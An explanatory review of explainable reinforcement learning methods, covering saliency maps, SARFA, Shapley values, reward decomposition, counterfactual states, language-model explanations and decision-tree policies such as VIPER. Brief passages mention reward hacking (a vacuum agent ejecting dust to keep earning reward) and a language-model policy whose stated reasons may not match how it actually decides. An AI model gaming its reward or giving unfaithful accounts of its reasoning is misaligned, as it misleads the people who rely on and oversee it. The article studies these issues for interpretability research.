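# Explainable reinforcement learning: how its methods are tested, and whether results from simple environments carry over to complex tasks

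## What is there to explain in a reinforcement learning agent?

Reinforcement learning (RL) means training a computer program, the agent, by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible over time. Researchers have applied it to board games, video games, robots, traffic signals and the planning of medical treatment. The agents often perform well, but nobody can readily say why. Explainable reinforcement learning (XRL) develops methods that aim to make an agent's actions, general behavior or training understandable to people.

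Dazeley, Vamplew and Cruz (2021), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI*, illustrate the need for explanation with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo's 37th move surprised Lee and the commentators and changed the course of the game. David Silver, a DeepMind researcher, reportedly had no insight into the move until he had gone through the program's calculations, which most people affected by an RL agent cannot do.

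### A lander with four choices

In Gymnasium's *Lunar Lander*, a small simulated task, a craft starts at the top of the screen with a random push and has to come down on a landing pad. The environment, the world in which the agent acts and receives reward, is a two-dimensional physics simulation. At every time step the agent receives a state of eight numbers: two for position, two for velocity, one each for the craft's angle and rate of turn, and one for each leg, showing whether it touches the ground. The agent then takes one of four actions: do nothing, or fire the left, right or main engine.

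After each action, the agent receives a reward, which is a single number. The lander gains points for moving closer to the pad and for slowing down, and loses points for tilting. It gains 10 points for each leg on the ground, and loses 0.3 points for every frame the main engine fires and 0.03 for every frame a side engine fires. A safe landing adds 100 points and a crash subtracts 100. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a total of 200 points counts as solving the task.

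Such a set-up is formally called a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function giving the probability of each next state, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. In *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of their standard textbook, Sutton and Barto treat this as a requirement on the state, which must contain everything about the past that matters for the future. A lander state without velocities would not meet this requirement, because a craft hovering at some height would have the same state as one falling through that height.

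What the agent tries to maximise is the return, the discounted sum of rewards from time t onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes more far-sighted, as Barto writes in *Reinforcement Learning*. If a safe landing is 200 steps away, its 100 points are worth about 13 points now at γ = 0.99, and less than a millionth of a point at γ = 0.9.

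The agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state, either always the same action or one drawn from a set of probabilities. A Q-value, written Q(s, a), is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. One classic algorithm, Q-learning, estimates Q-values for the best possible policy by repeatedly correcting old guesses:

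Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Here s′ is the next state, the maximum is over the actions a′ available there, and α sets the size of the correction. Over repeated updates, a good or bad ending changes the estimates for the actions that led to it, one step further back at a time. Once the estimates are good, the agent can take the action with the highest Q-value.

The lander's state contains continuous quantities, so a person can't read the whole policy from a table, as they could if there were only a few dozen possible states. Deep RL therefore uses a neural network, a large adjustable formula, to compute the action or the Q-values from the state. These networks usually have thousands if not millions of parameters, according to *Explainability in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez, 2020). Suppose a network gives Q-values of 42 for firing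 the main engine and 31 for doing nothing. These values show which action ranks higher, but not which of the eight inputs made the difference. They also don't show whether the 11 extra points stand for a softer descent, a better position or a crash avoided, because the Q-value adds all of those together.

### Why an explanation for a classifier is not enough

Most work on explaining AI has dealt with supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples labelled with the right answer. *Learning to Play* (2026) gives the example of a large set of pictures, each labelled "dog" or "cat". An explanation of one classification has to connect a picture to a label, and anyone can check the label by looking at the picture. A policy similarly takes in a state and outputs an action. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, note that researchers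 can therefore apply many classifier methods to a single action with little change, but argue that these methods miss much of what makes an agent act.

One gap is that the lander has no labels to learn from, because nobody gives it a list of correct engine firings. According to Sutton and Barto's *Introduction*, the learner "must discover which actions yield the most reward by trying them". When the craft crashes, the penalty arrives after a long run of choices, any of which may have been the mistake. Working out which actions caused the crash is called credit assignment, and *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) lists it among the difficulties particular to RL. The person explaining the agent faces this difficulty too, because whether firing the main engine at step 80 is good or bad depends on what the policy does from step 81 onwards.

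An agent's actions also affect what it sees next. A classifier's answer does not change the next picture it is given, but a lander that fires its left engine will be somewhere else a moment later. As Dazeley and colleagues stress, the agent reaches each state only because of what it did in the previous one, so the reasons for an action can lie well outside the current moment. Gajcin and Dusparic illustrate this with an agent on a grid that has to pick up a key and open the lock of the same colour, and that risks a large penalty if it steps on patches of ice. If a user asks why the agent moved right, a good answer could be that it picked up the blue key earlier, that it is heading for a distant goal, or that it prefers a fast route to a safe one. A saliency map, which marks the parts of the input that most affect the agent's choice, could highlight the ice or the lock but would not express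 any of these reasons.

This argument needs a qualification, because in a Markov decision process the policy's only input is the current state, so the past can affect the action only through that state. If the agent behaves differently once it holds the blue key, holding the key must be part of its input. The current state and the network's parameters together determine the action, or at least the probability of each action. They don't explain how the agent came to be in that state, or why training produced a network that reacts to it in this way. These are the questions that require methods beyond those used to explain classifiers.

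### Kinds of explanation, and who wants them

A local explanation covers one decision, such as the firing at step 80. A global explanation covers the whole policy, for example a rule that the lander brakes whenever it falls faster than a certain speed. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Puiutta and Veith, 2020), an early survey, also classifies explanations by when they arise. A post-hoc explanation comes after training, for an agent not built to be understandable. The alternative is an interpretable policy, which people can read directly, such as a small decision tree. Many authors call such policies "intrinsic" or "transparent".

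A surrogate is a simpler model that researchers train to imitate the agent and then read in its place. If the surrogate is a decision tree, it is as readable as any interpretable policy, but the network still chooses the agent's actions. The tree is therefore informative only to the extent that it matches what the network does, which is called its fidelity. Puiutta and Veith found that most methods up to 2020 worked by imitating and simplifying a complex model. However, *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026), a much larger review, lists 54 works on policies that are readable by design and 34 on surrogates. That comparison is loose, since 20 of the 54 concern policies split into subtasks, and only 12 of those 20 focus on interpretability.

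Authors also disagree about whether making a model readable worsens its performance. Puiutta and Veith expect simple models to perform worse. Heuillet and colleagues report that transparent RL algorithms can mostly match the best results, but that the large majority of them target one specific task. Both observations can be true, because a designer who knows the task can build in the structure it needs, and that structure may be of little use elsewhere.

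Which kind of explanation is useful depends on who is asking. Suppose a hospital uses an RL agent to recommend treatments.

- A developer might ask: "Is the agent relying on a measurement that only happens to go along with recovery?" Developers also look for reward hacking, in which an agent finds a way to score well without doing the job. Gajcin and Dusparic's example is a vacuum cleaner that ejects the dust it has collected so that it can go on cleaning.
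- A doctor, the domain expert here, might ask: "Which of this patient's readings led to the recommendation, and when should I overrule it?"
- The patient, as the affected user, might ask: "What would have to be different for me to get another treatment?"

Heuillet and colleagues add executives and regulators, who want to know whether a system complies with the law. Gajcin and Dusparic observe that most XRL methods produce technical explanations for developers and experts, which other people may not understand.

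### How the field grew

Attempts to make programs explain themselves go back to the rule-based systems of the 1970s. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) traces the surge of interest in explainable RL to a programme run by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. DARPA planned the programme in 2015 and ran it from 2017 to 2021, according to XAITK, the site for the programme's software toolkit. The agency picked two areas of work, according to its *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* page. Sorting events in multimedia data for intelligence analysts represented classification, and controlling autonomous systems on simulated missions represented reinforcement learning.

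Gunning and Aha (2019), in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, describe the eleven teams that developed the methods. Six worked on the autonomy problem, and three of those also worked on data analytics. A team at Carnegie Mellon University set out to create "a new discipline of explainable RL". The programme intended its explanations for end users, who would have questions such as "Why did you do that?" and "When do you fail?", and it required experiments with people to measure whether the explanations helped. Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021), who took part in the programme, later concluded that explanations need to be closely tailored to the situation in which people will use them.

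The literature then expanded quickly. In 2022, Milani and colleagues found 92 papers that met their criteria and discussed 49 of them. Saulières covers more than 250 papers published through 2024, but uses a broader definition that includes some work not aimed at explanation. RL as a whole also grew. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) counts about 138 RL papers at five major conferences in 2017 and about 1,202 in 2025, and suggests that the use of RL to train language models drove part of the recent rise. Common test beds in XRL are Gym (the library of standard tasks that includes the lander), Atari video games, and Roboschool (a collection of simulated robots).

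### Five explanation targets

An explanation target is what a method tries to explain. Surveys classify these targets differently, and Saulières notes that there is no consensus. *BXRL* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, 2026) combines the categories of three surveys into five targets and counts the surveyed papers under each. The questions below apply these five categories to the lander.

| Explanation target | Example question | Papers |
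|---|---|---|
| Action | Why did the agent fire the main engine at step 80 of this episode? | 105 |
| Trajectory | Which moments in this episode decided whether the craft landed safely? | 11 |
| Policy | How does the agent decide in general? | 192 |
| Objective | What is the agent trying to achieve? | 3 |
| Learning | How did training lead to this policy? | 17 |

Policies and single actions account for 297 of the 328 entries, about nine in ten. They also have the closest counterparts in supervised learning, where researchers explain either the whole model or a single prediction. Far fewer papers deal with the course of an episode or the history of training, although delayed effects and self-generated experience are what distinguish RL from supervised learning.

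The small counts call for some caution because the surveys use different categories. All three have categories for actions and policies, but trajectories, objectives and learning each have a category in only one survey. A paper that might have belonged in one of these rarer categories could easily have been counted under actions or policies. Rachum and colleagues, for instance, treat reward decomposition, which splits a Q-value into parts such as fuel and safety, as a way of explaining actions, while Milani and colleagues put it with the learning process. Sorting alone cannot explain such a large concentration on actions and policies, but the count of 3 for objectives is not a reliable measure of how many researchers have worked on them.

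Rachum and colleagues think all five rows leave out behaviour, meaning a pattern that recurs across many episodes. Their main example comes from a grocery warehouse where three robots collided and started a large fire. Observers had seen the robots "play chicken", driving at each other at high speed and swerving at the last moment. An explanation of one action or one episode might fit only the circumstances of a single near miss. An explanation of the whole policy would also cover how the robots stack boxes and scan barcodes, which is irrelevant here. Explanations of objectives or learning are not mainly about the agent's actions.

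Their other example is a stronger case against single-action explanations. A music recommender with millions of songs works well, except that it answers 10% of requests with "The Final Countdown". Any one of those recommendations may be reasonable, so explaining them one at a time would not reveal the fault, which is how often the song is recommended. Some existing tools partly address the problem. One is ASQ-IT, a search interface that lets a user describe a situation and watch recorded scenes that match it, but it does not measure how strongly an agent tends to act in some way or explain why. Rachum and colleagues propose to fill this gap by expressing each behaviour as a number computed from the policy, but they have not yet built a method that explains such a number.

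## How do methods explain a single action?

Suppose a user asks why the lander fired its main engine at step 80. The answer could be the inputs that mattered most, the rewards the agent expected to gain or lose, or a similar situation in which it would have acted differently. Methods exist for each type of answer. Some only query the agent's outputs, while others require access to its inner layers or require the agent to be trained in a special way.

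### Saliency maps

A natural test for an agent that plays from the screen is to hide some of the pixels it receives and see whether its output changes. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2017) applied this test to six Atari games. The study blurred a small region of the screen rather than covering it with a grey square, because the square's colour and edges could themselves change the output. In the table-tennis game Pong, blurring the ball spreads out its pixels, which makes its position uncertain without adding a new object to the screen.

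The method starts with the current frame I and a blurred copy A of the whole frame, and mixes the two:

I′ = I ⊙ (1 − M) + A ⊙ M

M is a mask of numbers between 0 and 1, highest at a chosen point (i, j) and fading with distance, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The result, I′, is blurry around the chosen point and unchanged far away from it. The network then processes both frames, and the saliency of the point is

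S(i, j) = ½ ‖ℓ(I) − ℓ(I′)‖²

Here ℓ is the logits, the raw scores (one per action) that the network turns into action probabilities, and the squared double bars denote the sum of the squared differences. Greydanus and colleagues repeated this calculation at every fifth pixel across and down to make a map, which they laid over the game in colour. They made a second map the same way from the network's estimate of future reward. The method needs these two outputs, but no knowledge of how the network computes them.

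Greydanus and colleagues studied a Pong agent that beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot that the opponent could not return. From watching it play, they thought that it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed for the top. But their saliency maps suggested that, as the ball approached, the agent's output depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that works because the game is deterministic. This goes somewhat beyond the evidence. The network also had a memory of earlier frames, which blurring one frame leaves intact, so a low score for the ball does not prove that the agent ignored it.

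The researchers got a firmer result by testing agents that they had deliberately given a weakness. They added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed an expert player's most likely move, and trained some agents to copy the expert with these hints available. Control agents got random pixels in the same place. The two groups looked similar when they played, but their saliency maps clearly differed in all three games tested. Later studies still use the blurring method. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adapts it to measure changes in a layer inside the network. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) compares it with related methods that cover patches completely or apply many random masks.

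The saliency formula can wrongly give a high value to a change that doesn't affect the agent's behavior, because it adds up the squared changes in the scores (logits) of all the actions. Suppose a blur raises each of four logits by 2. The saliency is ½ × 4 × 2² = 8, but the agent acts exactly as before because the action probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

*Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) shows a similar problem in a chess position. The program Stockfish moves a white bishop to b6, where it traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen has no part in this tactic, but removing it makes every move worse, so the older methods mark it as important. They also mark a black pawn on c6, because removing it improves a different bishop move, even though the value of the chosen move stays the same.

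Their method, SARFA (Specific and Relevant Feature Attribution), tries to keep only the changes that concern the chosen action â. It removes one feature, such as a chess piece, which turns the state s into s′. It then converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1, and measures how much of its share the chosen action loses:

P(s, â) = exp Q(s, â) / Σ exp Q(s, a)

Δp = P(s, â) − P(s′, â)

If losing the queen lowers all Q-values equally, the shares stay the same and Δp is 0. To deal with the pawn, SARFA leaves out the chosen action and computes the shares of the remaining actions among themselves, before and after the removal. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, shows how far those shares have moved. The final score S is the harmonic mean of Δp and a quantity K that shrinks as D grows:

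K = 1 / (1 + D)

S = 2KΔp / (K + Δp)

For example, suppose the lander fires its main engine, an action with a Q-value of 2, and each of the other three actions has a Q-value of 1.

| Effect of hiding an input | Δp | K | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four Q-values fall by 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Only the main engine's value falls, from 2 to 0 | 0.37 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Only the left engine's value rises, from 1 to 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

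SARFA handles the queen's case (first row) correctly. In the last row, as in the pawn's case, the main engine's probability falls only because another action has improved. The score would be 0.40 without the discount, so K makes little difference here. With three other actions that start out equally likely, K cannot fall below about 0.48, however large the shift. A chess position usually offers dozens of moves, so K can fall further and discount the score more. SARFA therefore reduces the scores of such features but does not always remove them.

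SARFA needs only the agent's Q-values, so Puri and colleagues could use it on Stockfish as well as on RL agents for Go and three Atari games. But it tests features one at a time. If two inputs carry the same information, hiding either one leaves the output unchanged because the other is still there, so both seem unimportant.

### Shapley values

Shapley values avoid this problem by considering every combination of inputs. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953 as a way to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants. Let F be a set of n players, and let v(C) be what a group C of them achieves without the others. The Shapley value of player i is

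φᵢ = Σ [ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over all groups C that do not contain i. The second bracket is what player i adds on joining the group. The first is the share of all possible joining orders in which exactly that group is already there. A player's Shapley value is therefore its average contribution if the players join one by one in random order.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, give the example of a parliament with parties of 49, 49 and 2 members. Any two parties have a majority, so the one that joins second always turns defeat into victory. Each party comes second in a third of the orders, and each gets ⅓, including the party with two members. Shapley's rule is the only one that meets four conditions:

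- The shares add up to the total.
- Players who always contribute equally get equal shares.
- Players who never make a difference get nothing.
- If two games are combined, so are the shares.

When Shapley values explain an action, the players are the features of the state, and v(C) is the probability of the action when the agent knows only the features in C. A policy normally needs all its inputs. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (Beechey, Smith and Şimşek, 2023) therefore averages the policy's output over the states the agent visits in which the known features have their current values, weighting each state by how often it occurs. The framework is called SVERL, for Shapley Values for Explaining Reinforcement Learning.

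The main point is that a feature can affect an agent's action without affecting how well the agent does. The 2025 work illustrates this with a car that follows road signs, each showing a direction and a distance. At the first junction, the sign points right and shows 10 miles, and the car turns right, although the road to the left is just as short. At the second junction, the sign points left and shows 2 miles, and a wrong turn would take the car off the map. The car loses 1 point for every action and gains 10 for arriving, so the return is 8 from the first junction and 9 from the second. The table gives the Shapley values, which are the same for direction and distance in this example.

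| Sign | Effect on the probability of the turn taken | Effect on expected return | Effect on predicted return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 10 miles | +0.25 | 0 | −0.25 |
| Left, 2 miles | +0.25 | +2.5 | +0.25 |

The car turns the right way half the time when neither feature is known, and every time when at least one is. The first feature added therefore contributes 0.5 and the second contributes nothing, so each feature averages 0.25 across the two possible orders.

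To explain expected return, Beechey and colleagues hide features from the car at one junction only. At the first junction, hiding them makes no difference, because both roads lead to a return of 8. At the second, a car that guesses gets 9 or −1, which averages 4. Knowing one of the two features raises the average to 9, and they share the gain of 5.

The last column concerns an observer who predicts the return from part of the sign, while the car sees all of it. Without any information, the observer's best prediction is 8.5, the average return at the two junctions. Learning either that the distance is 10 miles or that the sign points right lowers the prediction to 8.

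Some earlier researchers had applied standard Shapley software to an agent's value estimates, which predict how well the agent will do. Beechey and colleagues used noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) in 2023 to show that the result does not explain the agent's performance. An agent that plays perfectly against a perfect opponent always draws, so its predicted return is 0 in every state and every square gets a Shapley value of 0, even when the opponent has two in a row and the agent must block. When the researchers instead measured how hiding squares affected the agent's play and its results, the opponent's two squares came out as the most important.

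Contributions can also be negative. In a simulated taxi task, knowing the destination before picking up the passenger lowers the expected return. An agent that knows the destination but not where the passenger is waiting becomes more likely to drive to the destination too early.

The averaging step leads to a disagreement about what it means for an agent to use a feature. In the road-sign example, direction and distance always go together. If the car's program reads only the direction, averaging over visited states still gives the distance half the credit, because the distance alone is enough to predict the turn. The alternative is to fill in missing features with values drawn at random from all visited states, whatever the known features are. An unused feature then gets zero credit, but the procedure evaluates the policy in states that cannot occur, such as a lander high above the ground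 with one leg touching it.

Beechey and colleagues prefer the averaging method. They argue that neural networks tend to use all their inputs to some degree, and that a policy's response to an impossible state is hard to interpret. These arguments are reasonable, but the best method depends on the question. A hospital's developer who wants to know whether the agent relies on a measurement that is merely correlated with recovery could be misled by the averaging method, because it gives credit to such a measurement whether or not the network uses it.

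SVERL requires the policy's action probabilities and an estimate of how often the agent visits each state. Explaining the return also requires finding out how the agent would perform with features hidden, for example by running it in a simulator. Beechey and colleagues first showed the method on small grids, the taxi task and a 4 × 4 version of the puzzle game Minesweeper. The number of feature combinations doubles with every added feature, so larger tasks need approximations such as those in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025).

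### Reward decomposition

Like a Q-value, a Shapley value for expected return mixes all kinds of reward together. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, keep them apart. Designers often build a reward by adding up several terms, as in the lander's case. Juozapaitis and colleagues pass these terms to the agent separately, and the agent learns a Q-value Q_c(s, a) for each reward type c. The ordinary Q-value is their sum:

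Q(s, a) = Σ Q_c(s, a)

The agent still takes the action with the highest total. The difference between two actions now splits into one number per reward type:

Δ_c = Q_c(s, a₁) − Q_c(s, a₂)

Juozapaitis and colleagues use the term "reward difference explanation" for a list of the differences in expected future reward between two actions, with one number for each part of the reward. For example, for a lander whose reward includes a time penalty, the differences between firing the main engine and doing nothing might be +7 for crash, +2 for position, −3 for fuel and −2 for time. The total is +4, so the agent fires the engine.

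With ten or more reward types, such a list would be hard to take in. The minimal sufficient explanation gives only enough reasons to account for the choice. The method adds up the disadvantages of the chosen action, here 3 + 2 = 5, and finds the smallest set of advantages with a larger total. The crash advantage is 7, which is enough by itself, so it is the only reason in the set. The better position also favours firing, but the agent would have fired without it.

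A second set contains the disadvantages that make those advantages necessary. It is the smallest group of disadvantages whose total exceeds the sum of the first set without its smallest advantage. In the example, crash is the only advantage in the first set, so removing it leaves zero and any single disadvantage is enough. Ties go to the largest, which is fuel. The explanation is then that the agent fired because it expected this to reduce the crash penalty, despite the fuel used.

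If the crash difference were only +4, crash alone would no longer outweigh the 5 points of disadvantages, and the explanation would need both crash and position. Fuel alone does not exceed the 4 points left after removing position, so the second set would contain both fuel and time.

These explanations depend on how the agent learned its separate Q-values. An earlier algorithm, HRA, trained each one as if the agent would go on to do whatever was best for that reward type alone. Juozapaitis and colleagues show how this can fail in a grid world with cliffs, gold and treasure, where an HRA agent standing directly below the treasure kept walking into a wall until the episode ended. Taking the treasure would have ended the episode at once. When the agent walked into the wall instead, its estimates still included both rewards, because one assumed it would later fetch the gold and another assumed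 it would later take the treasure.

Their own algorithm, drQ, updates every Q_c with the same next action a⁺, the one with the highest total:

Q_c(s, a) is moved towards r_c + γ Q_c(s′, a⁺)

For agents that store their values in a table, it has been proved that the separate Q-values converge to the correct ones for the best policy. There was no such proof for neural networks, but their Q-values showed almost no deviation from the true values, which could be computed in the grid world.

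They also split the lander's reward into eight parts and found that the agent's choices depended almost entirely on shaping rewards, which designers add to guide learning. Near the landing pad, where a crash should have been the main concern, the minimal explanation for firing the main engine consisted mostly of the rewards for low speed and closeness to the pad.

The main strength of reward decomposition is that the agent chooses by adding up these numbers, so the differences between actions' numbers determine its choice. The numbers are still only predictions. The HRA agent's numbers explain why it walked into the wall, but they describe rewards it would never collect. The method also has to be in place before training, because an agent that has learned only total Q-values has no separate values for each type of reward.

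### Counterfactual states

A counterfactual describes what would have happened, or what the agent would have done, had something been different. *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) defines a counterfactual state as one that differs minimally from the original but in which the agent chooses a different action. Reward decomposition, by contrast, compares two actions in the same state. Gajcin and Dusparic credit Olson, Khanna and colleagues with the first method for generating counterfactuals for RL agents. In one of the paper's Space Invaders examples, the agent moves left and shoots. In the counterfactual image, one enemy is missing and the agent moves right.

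Searching directly for pixel changes that alter the action does not work well, because the search can produce changes too small for a person to see or a picture that looks nothing like the game. Olson and colleagues therefore trained several neural networks to generate realistic pictures.

1. An encoder compresses the game picture into 16 numbers. Its training removes whatever would let another network, the discriminator, predict the agent's action from those numbers.
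2. A generator redraws the picture from the 16 numbers and the agent's action probabilities. Since the 16 numbers hold little information about the action, the generator has to get it from the probabilities.
3. A further pair of networks, a Wasserstein autoencoder, learns a compact map of the activity in the agent's second-to-last layer. Starting from the point for the current state, the method moves a short way across this map until the new action becomes likely.
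4. The generator receives the action probabilities for the new point together with the original 16 numbers, and draws the counterfactual picture.

The third step avoids simply setting the probability of the desired action to 1. The agent rarely produces such extreme probabilities, so the generator would produce unconvincing pictures from them. The procedure needs access to the agent's inner layers and a large record of its play, which was 25 million time steps in the experiments.

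*GANterfactual-RL* (Huber, Demmler and colleagues, 2023) points out that nothing in this training directly ensures that the finished picture makes the agent choose the new action. Its simpler method treats the task like turning photographs of horses into zebras. It groups pictures of states by the action the agent takes in them, such as going left or right, and a network called StarGAN learns to translate pictures from one class to another. To keep the changes small, the network is also trained so that translating a picture to another class and back restores the original. The method needs only a record of states and the actions the agent took in them.

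In one example from Pacman, the agent does not take the shortest path to a pill. It might be avoiding a ghost, or it might not have recognised the path. In the counterfactual image, the ghost is gone and the agent takes the shortest path, which suggests that it was avoiding the ghost.

Huber and colleagues then fed the generated pictures back to the agents. Depending on the agent, their pictures produced the intended action in 46% to 70% of cases, compared with 17% to 28% for the method of Olson and colleagues. Still, 30% to 54% of the new pictures were wrong about the agent they were meant to explain. A likely reason is that StarGAN learns an approximation of how the agent chooses, without querying the agent during training.

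The test was also somewhat artificial. The Atari agents normally receive four successive frames, which show how objects move, but the method generates only one. Huber and colleagues therefore gave the agent four copies of that frame, so nothing in the scene moved. As a result, the method cannot offer explanations that involve motion, such as "the agent would have waited if the ghost had been moving away".

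Neither method shows what would have happened after the different action. Olson and colleagues leave these long-term effects to future work. Predicting them requires a model of how the environment responds, such as a causal model.

### Explanations in words

Heat maps, Shapley values and reward differences are hard for non-experts to read, and users may not know which one fits their question. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses large language models to choose the method and describe its result. A user types a question about an agent that controls the water levels in four connected tanks. One language model selects a tool, such as Shapley values, a decomposed Q-value or a counterfactual. Another explains the output in words, using background knowledge about the tanks. With GPT-4.1, the system chose the correct tool for 96.7% of questions.

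The system can also answer questions that earlier methods could not. If a user asks what a more cautious controller would have done, a language model translates "cautious" into a number α between 0 and 1, and the simulated controller moves only that fraction of the way towards each new setting. For reward decomposition, a language model rewrites the reward function's code to return the parts separately, and a simulator adds up each part over the predicted future. The agent therefore needs no special training, as long as a simulator is available. The 96.7% figure measures only whether the system picked the right tool. A language model then interprets the tool's output in words, and may add things that the tool did not find.

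Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models*, explain an agent's actions without access to its internal workings. They record what the agent does in many states and train a decision tree to imitate it. To explain a single action, they extract the path through the tree that leads to it, a short list of conditions such as "room 3 is unexplored", and have a language model put it into words. An earlier study, *Understanding Your Agent* (2023), found that language models invented far less when given such a path than when given raw samples of the agent's behaviour. In some cases, models given raw samples invented more than models given no information about the agent.

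Zhang and colleagues describe the results as "plausible explanations", and one of their examples shows why they are only plausible. In a simulated search and rescue task, an engineer moves east. An engineer who clears rubble as soon as possible would make that move, and so would one who explores every room first. A tree trained on many actions can often tell the two apart, because the explorer's tree mostly checks for unexplored rooms and the other mostly checks for rubble. In this study the researchers also knew the true reason, since they had written the engineers' rules. With a trained neural network, there is no known reason to check the explanation against.

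More observations do not fully solve the problem. In the road-sign example, a car that reads only the direction and a car that also uses the distance make the same turn at both junctions. Any method that uses only states and actions has to give the same explanation for both cars, although they work differently inside. *Textual Explanations and Their Evaluations for Reinforcement Learning Policy* (2026) proposes turning the text of an explanation into rules and checking whether they are correct. This check can reveal a false description of what the agent does, but even if a rule fits every action, the agent may be using a different rule that produces the same actions.

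An agent that describes its own reasons may not avoid this difficulty. *Why2Speak* (2026) examines a policy that is a language model and writes out its reasoning, which a classifier sorts into five types of intervention. Before RL, the stated type matched the correct label in about 38% of cases. Training for accuracy raised this to about 43%, and training aimed at faithful reasoning raised it to about 47%. According to the paper, this agreement does not show that the stated reasons are the model's real ones, since a model can learn to name the correct reason while deciding on some other basis. *Why2Speak* also uses probes, small classifiers that try to read information from a network's internal activity. However, the activity they read already contained the explanation the model had just written, so a probe might be picking up that text rather than a reason that existed before it.

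## How do methods explain a whole policy?

To predict how the lander will act on its next descent, a user needs a description of the whole policy, not just an explanation of the firing at step 80. A deep RL policy covers far more states than anyone could look through, so researchers copy it into a simpler form, show selected parts of it, or instead train a policy that is simple enough to read.

### Copying an agent into a decision tree

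A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no comparisons, such as "is the craft falling faster than 0.3?", that ends in an action. People can follow a small tree by hand. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a neural network that already performs well. The main aim was to prove mathematically that a controller is safe, which is much harder for a neural network than for a tree.

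The obvious approach would be to record the network at work and fit a tree to its states and actions. But the tree will make some mistakes, and these lead to states that the network never entered, so the tree has no examples to follow there. VIPER deals with this by using a loop from an earlier imitation algorithm, DAGGER:

1. Run the network and record the states it visits and the action it takes in each.
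2. Draw training examples from the record, favouring states where a wrong action would be costly.
3. Fit a decision tree to these examples.
4. Run the tree, and add the states it visits to the record, together with the action the network would have taken in each.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 many times and keep the best tree.

The weighting in step 2 is VIPER's own addition. The weight of a state is

w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

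where V(s) is the return the network can expect from that state, and the minimum is over all actions. If the network always takes the action with the highest Q-value, V(s) is simply that highest value.

Suppose a driving agent can hold its speed, brake or accelerate. On an empty road, the Q-values of these actions might be 10, 9.8 and 9.9, so the weight is 10 − 9.8 = 0.2. Close behind a stopped car, they might be 1, 4 and −6, so the weight is 4 − (−6) = 10, and VIPER is 50 times as likely to draw this state as the empty-road one. A tree too small to get everything right will therefore tend to make its mistakes on the empty road.

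Bastani and colleagues use a corridor to show why counting how often a policy agrees with the best policy is a poor guide to how much reward it earns. The agent starts in the middle. The largest reward is to the left, but the agent has to step down at one spot to collect it, and gets nothing if it walks past. The reward at the right end is smaller by less than a point. A policy of always going left matches the best policy everywhere except at the spot where the agent should step down, but it earns nothing, while a policy of always going right matches the best policy almost nowhere and earns nearly the maximum.

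The weighting made a large difference in Atari Pong, where VIPER needed a tree of 769 nodes (comparisons and end points) for a perfect score and DAGGER needed 7,967. The tree received the positions and speeds of the ball and paddle rather than the screen. For cart-pole, the task of balancing a pole on a moving cart, 3 nodes were enough. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that large trees are not really readable, because a person could not work through a deep tree unaided, even though one can always list the comparisons that led to an action.

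In a simplified version of Pong, VIPER produced a 31-node tree that seemed to play perfectly, but a software check showed that it could still lose. If the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle moved back and forth and might miss it. The original network did not have this flaw. Bastani and colleagues added one comparison at the top of the tree and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

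The flaw and the proof are both real if the tree controls the paddle. But if the network stays in control and the tree only explains it, a user would be misled into worrying about a fault that the network doesn't have and trusting a guarantee that nobody has proved for it. Milani and colleagues write of such methods that "the explanation is still the approximated model, not the original policy". Even a tree with high fidelity can differ from the network in the few states that matter most.

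### Training a readable policy from the start

*Iterative Bounding MDPs* (Topin, Milani and colleagues, 2021) avoids the problem by making the tree the policy. Its method, CUSTARD, makes building the tree part of the agent's task. At the start of every time step, the agent has only the possible range of each quantity in the state. It can make a query, which narrows one range but incurs a small penalty. It can then make another query or take a real action, which resets all the ranges.

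For example, suppose the lander's falling speed is between 0 and 1. The agent checks whether the speed is above 0.5. If it is, the range becomes 0.5 to 1, and the agent fires the main engine. If not, the range becomes 0 to 0.5, and the agent does nothing. These steps form a tree with one comparison.

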